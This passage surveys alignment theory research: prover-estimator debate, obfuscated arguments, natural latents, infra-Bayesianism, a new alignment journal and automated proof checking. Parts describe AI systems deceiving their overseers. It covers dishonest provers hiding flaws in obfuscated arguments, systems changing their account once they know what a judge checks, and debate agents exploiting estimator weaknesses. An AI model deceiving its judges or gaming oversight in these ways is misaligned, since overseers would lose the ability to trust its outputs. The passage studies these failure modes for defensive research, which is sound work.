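Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restored branching and changed the debaters' roles. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and must defend that part in the next round. She gains points only by being right about the direction of his errors.

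Suppose one of Alice's ten claims about divisors is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't reliably find a mistake in these probabilities, so her obfuscated argument gains her almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average score low, whatever argument the prover uses. Computer scientists call such a guarantee soundness. They also proved a completeness guarantee, that an honest prover can win, but only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

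For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. If two of the eight, chosen at random, actually found the opposite, only 6 of the 12 support her claim, which is not a majority. Each of the eight has a 25% chance of being one of those two, and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a proof has 100 steps that must all be right, and exactly one is wrong, equally likely to be any of them. Each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

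An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will tend to lose, because the judge can't distinguish them from dishonest arguments of the same form. Adding evidence makes an argument more stable but can also require much more work. The proof's limit on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in a round, so the factor for twelve studies in one round is about 69 billion.

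The main theorem in the first version was wrong. It defined stability with conditional probabilities, which depend on whether other parts are true. Three computer scientists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found the error, repaired the theorem by using each part's overall probability instead, and became co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, thirteen months after the original.

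### What readers disputed

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes admired the mathematics but thought the paper's title was misleading. Barnes explained that the original problem was to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge who rejects everything that might be obfuscated is safe from deception but hasn't solved that problem. Jacob Pfau thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't thought they were a problem only for completeness, so the result should change their views considerably.

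The phrase "obfuscated arguments problem" had covered both soundness and completeness. With separate terms, Barnes and Pfau could say exactly what the theorem achieved and what was still missing. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. The corrected paper has the same title, but its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that the theorem assumes both can use the same set of functions, as two copies of one model could. He was surprised that the paper hadn't explained this in plainer words, and suggested that he and his colleagues forgot to because they had worked with the assumption for so long. As in Shah's short theorem about coherence, the formulas made an important assumption easy to miss.

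The standard definitions also let outsiders reject the whole approach and work on an alternative. In *How to Avoid Debate*, the MIT researchers Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that the two AI systems will be equally capable or that one will be truthful, and they want a human to check a single system instead. Others had proved that this can't work efficiently for every computation that consults a black box, so Chen and colleagues mainly consider robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers change.

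A judge can then check a random sample. If 1% of the answers are wrong, 300 random checks will find at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time. Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a dishonest system could change its account once it knew what the judge was checking. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make the system commit at the start to checksums, short codes calculated from its questions and answers.

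Chen and colleagues borrow the example of a long legal contract from the 2023 paper. But that paper uses contracts partly because one misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, and a check that fails if any clause is wrong isn't robust. They suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people about the same point and taking a majority vote.

All these results also need an assumption connecting the theory to what training produces. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what someone would have to show before trusting an AI researcher trained this way: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The theorems mostly support the link between good play and honesty. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that agents in experiments on prover-estimator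 games didn't learn the honest strategies the theory predicts. Some exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and others settled into play that conveyed no useful information.

### From natural abstractions to natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis also began as an informal claim, roughly that the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will learn many of the same ones. If so, an AI might already have something close to the human concept of a tree, and researchers might be able to find it inside the network. They would especially like to find concepts related to what people value.

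Wentworth supported the natural abstraction hypothesis with several theorems, including one about which information survives passing along a very long chain of variables. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this work in detail on the Alignment Forum. They divided the hypothesis into separate claims, wrote out the main theorems with full definitions and proofs, and concluded that these left many of the important claims unproved. One weakness was that the theorems described infinite limits and didn't show how closely a finite system would match them.

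Wentworth and David Lorell have since developed a theory of natural latents. A latent variable is something people don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. The bias is approximately a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the bias, the morning's results give no further information about the afternoon's.
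- Redundancy: either set of results is enough to work out the bias.

Now suppose Mara and Joel make the same predictions about some observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Mara's satisfies redundancy and Joel's satisfies mediation. In the exact case, anyone who knows the value of Joel's variable can work out Mara's:

1. By redundancy, Mara's variable can be calculated from either observation, as f(X₁) or g(X₂), with the same result.
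2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Joel's variable is known, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too.
3. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary. Fixing Joel's variable therefore fixes Mara's.

This states precisely when one person can translate another's concept, a question that Kuhn discussed only in prose. The newer theorems also cover approximate cases, which answers part of the 2023 criticism. Forum readers have also corrected this work. In 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a result about approximate redundancy was wrong, and Lorell soon posted a version with a different measure of error.

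But a person and a superhuman AI won't make the same predictions, and nobody has shown that the concepts people most want to find, such as human values, meet the two conditions. Someone who doubted the original hypothesis for these reasons can accept the theorem and still doubt that it will help.

### Factored sets and infra-Bayesianism

Scott Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as a way to work out which variables come before others. The method describes every possible world by a set of independent factors. Suppose the factors are two coin tosses. Whether the first coin landed heads depends on one factor, and whether the coins match depends on both. The first variable comes before the second because the second depends on every factor the first does, plus another.

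In 2024 Garrabrant, Lang and four others restated the theory as "factored space models" for researchers who study cause and effect. These researchers usually draw graphs with arrows between variables, which work poorly when one variable is an exact function of others, as an object's position in a picture is a function of the pixels. Garrabrant and his co-authors showed that their models handle this case and generalize a standard theorem about the graphs. This gave causality researchers a reason to read the theory even if they had no interest in AI alignment.

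Infra-Bayesianism had precise definitions from the start but was hard to read. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it partly for the problem that Soares and Fallenstein called naturalized induction. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. A machine that is only a small part of the world can't contain such a description. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow hypotheses that leave some things open, and the agent picks the action with the best worst case:

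maximize over actions a: the minimum, over all probabilities P that the hypothesis allows, of EU(a) under P

For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the rest unspecified. An agent that accepts this hypothesis will bet on the digits it can predict and refuse even-money bets on the others, because in the worst case it would lose those bets.

The full theory requires much more advanced mathematics, and Adam Shimi and other forum researchers wrote guides to help people follow it. Few readers could have found an error in the original posts, so the posts' precision helped outside critics less than it might have. Kosoy has since restated some of the ideas as problems about multi-armed bandits, a standard topic in learning theory in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

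### A journal with paid reviewers

Kosoy is also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced the journal in *an alignment journal coming soon* as a place to publish theoretical and conceptual work, which they thought needed closer checking than a blog post gets but often didn't suit machine-learning conferences.

The founders of the Alignment Journal plan to pay reviewers about $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one schedule the journal has proposed, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived within three weeks. An excellent review within two weeks would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers that is printed with the accepted paper. Reviewers would stay anonymous during review, but the journal would normally name them once it accepted the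 paper.

Criticism of rejected papers would mostly stay private. The organisers tried paid reviews and reviewer abstracts on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, for about $850 per paper. They had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The first reports came promptly, but replies after the conference were slower.

The Alignment Journal started with eight senior editors. Its advisers include Christiano, Irving and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Papers must be correct, add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers. The last criterion could revive the arguments about priorities that Shah expected from reviewers. But the words "at least some" should let an editor accept a paper without deciding whether, for example, MIRI's priorities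 are right.

The editors also ask for negative results, including counterexamples, refutations and attempts at formalization that failed for a clear reason. Thornley's correction of the coherence claim would qualify. The editors will consider a conceptual argument if it is "precise enough to be wrong", but will normally reject an essay about a research agenda unless it makes a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Much of the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky would therefore still have to take place elsewhere.

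At first only invited authors could submit papers. The editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, but as of early December they don't seem to have announced the opening or published a first paper. It is too early to know whether paid review will find mistakes that forum readers miss.

### Objections to the journal's name and scope

The journal's name started an argument about what "alignment" means. One commenter on the first announcement thought "theoretical AI safety" would be more accurate. The commenter studied a safety question that need not involve alignment: which AI systems might be harmless, even if their values differ from ours, because they don't single-mindedly pursue outcomes.

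Another commenter asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy, since most of the key questions seemed philosophical. Jess Riedel, one of the managing editors, worried that appearing even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal, but also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered. The scope the editors later published includes decision theory and moral philosophy.

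A third reader said the announcement seemed written for LessWrong, citing phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact". Riedel replied that this was just how the founders tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording. The journal is meant to attract outside specialists, so its founders had good reason to change the wording before asking for papers.

### A proposed code for safety claims

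Navaie wants common standards for all venues. The code he proposed in July 2026 has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Funders, laboratories and journals could score a paper at one of three levels on each principle. In a trial on eight alignment papers, the scores were fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.79. The papers scored close to zero on the structured record of uncertainty.

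Nobody seems to have published a detailed objection to the code. Navaie himself acknowledges that a group adopting it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid. He claims that following the code would make the evidence easier for other people to inspect, not that it would show that a system is safe.

The code suits experiments better than theory, because independently checking a proof doesn't test the bridge assumption that connects it to real systems. Theorists would need to state that assumption as prominently as the theorem. The code's emphasis on uncertainty might encourage them to do so.

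### What cheap proofs leave undecided

AI systems can now prove major theorems, and Lean can check the proofs. Irving is a cofounder of Resolution, a nonprofit that applies heavy automation to alignment research, including theory. Such automation should make technical mistakes less common. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already checked their 2023 theorem about uncertain human judgements in Lean, mainly to learn the language. The constants in the Lean version differ from the printed ones, and the team advises readers to trust Lean's.

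Lean would have rejected an invalid proof of the first prover-estimator theorem too. An AI might then have found the repaired definition of stability, or a different one that also made a theorem true. Someone would still have had to decide which definition best described human arguments. Researchers have already used three definitions of the idea that a conclusion shouldn't depend on small mistakes:

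| Condition | Mistakes it allows | What it requires of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| K-Lipschitz, in the 2023 debate theorem | The probability of each human answer shifts by up to δ | Its probability shifts by less than K × δ |
| ρ-stable, in the corrected 2025 theorem | Each part is wrong with probability at most ε, possibly at the same time as other parts | It is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε |
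| ε-robust, in the single-system theorem | Up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong | It doesn't change |

None of them helps much with a contract of 1,000 clauses that must all be right. K and ρ would be about 1,000, and ε would have to be below 0.1%, so the judge would save little or no work. In other cases, the best choice depends on whether people make mistakes independently, make the same mistakes, or make only a few. Researchers would have to study human judges to find out which is true.

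The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* raises a similar problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed how to build stable arguments from independent pieces of evidence, but a judge can't verify independence just by asking the oracle. If three sources are each right 90% of the time, a majority of them is right 97.2% of the time if they are independent, but only 90% if they all copied the same report. The post's writer doesn't work on debate, and nobody who does had checked the analysis, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed the problem as open.

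AI referees have so far been better at finding errors than at judging importance. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which 22,977 papers each received an AI review for less than a dollar. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including the detection of technical errors. The AI's typical weaknesses included judging novelty and significance. Current models are stronger, but people who disagree about which problems matter may also disagree about whether an AI has judged a paper's importance correctly.

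Easily produced proofs could still help people argue about definitions. If Yudkowsky wrote down a definition of consequentialism, for example, Ngo could ask an AI to work out what follows from it and look for cases where it gave absurd results, as Thorstad did by hand with Dreamland. Yudkowsky could then revise the definition or defend those results.
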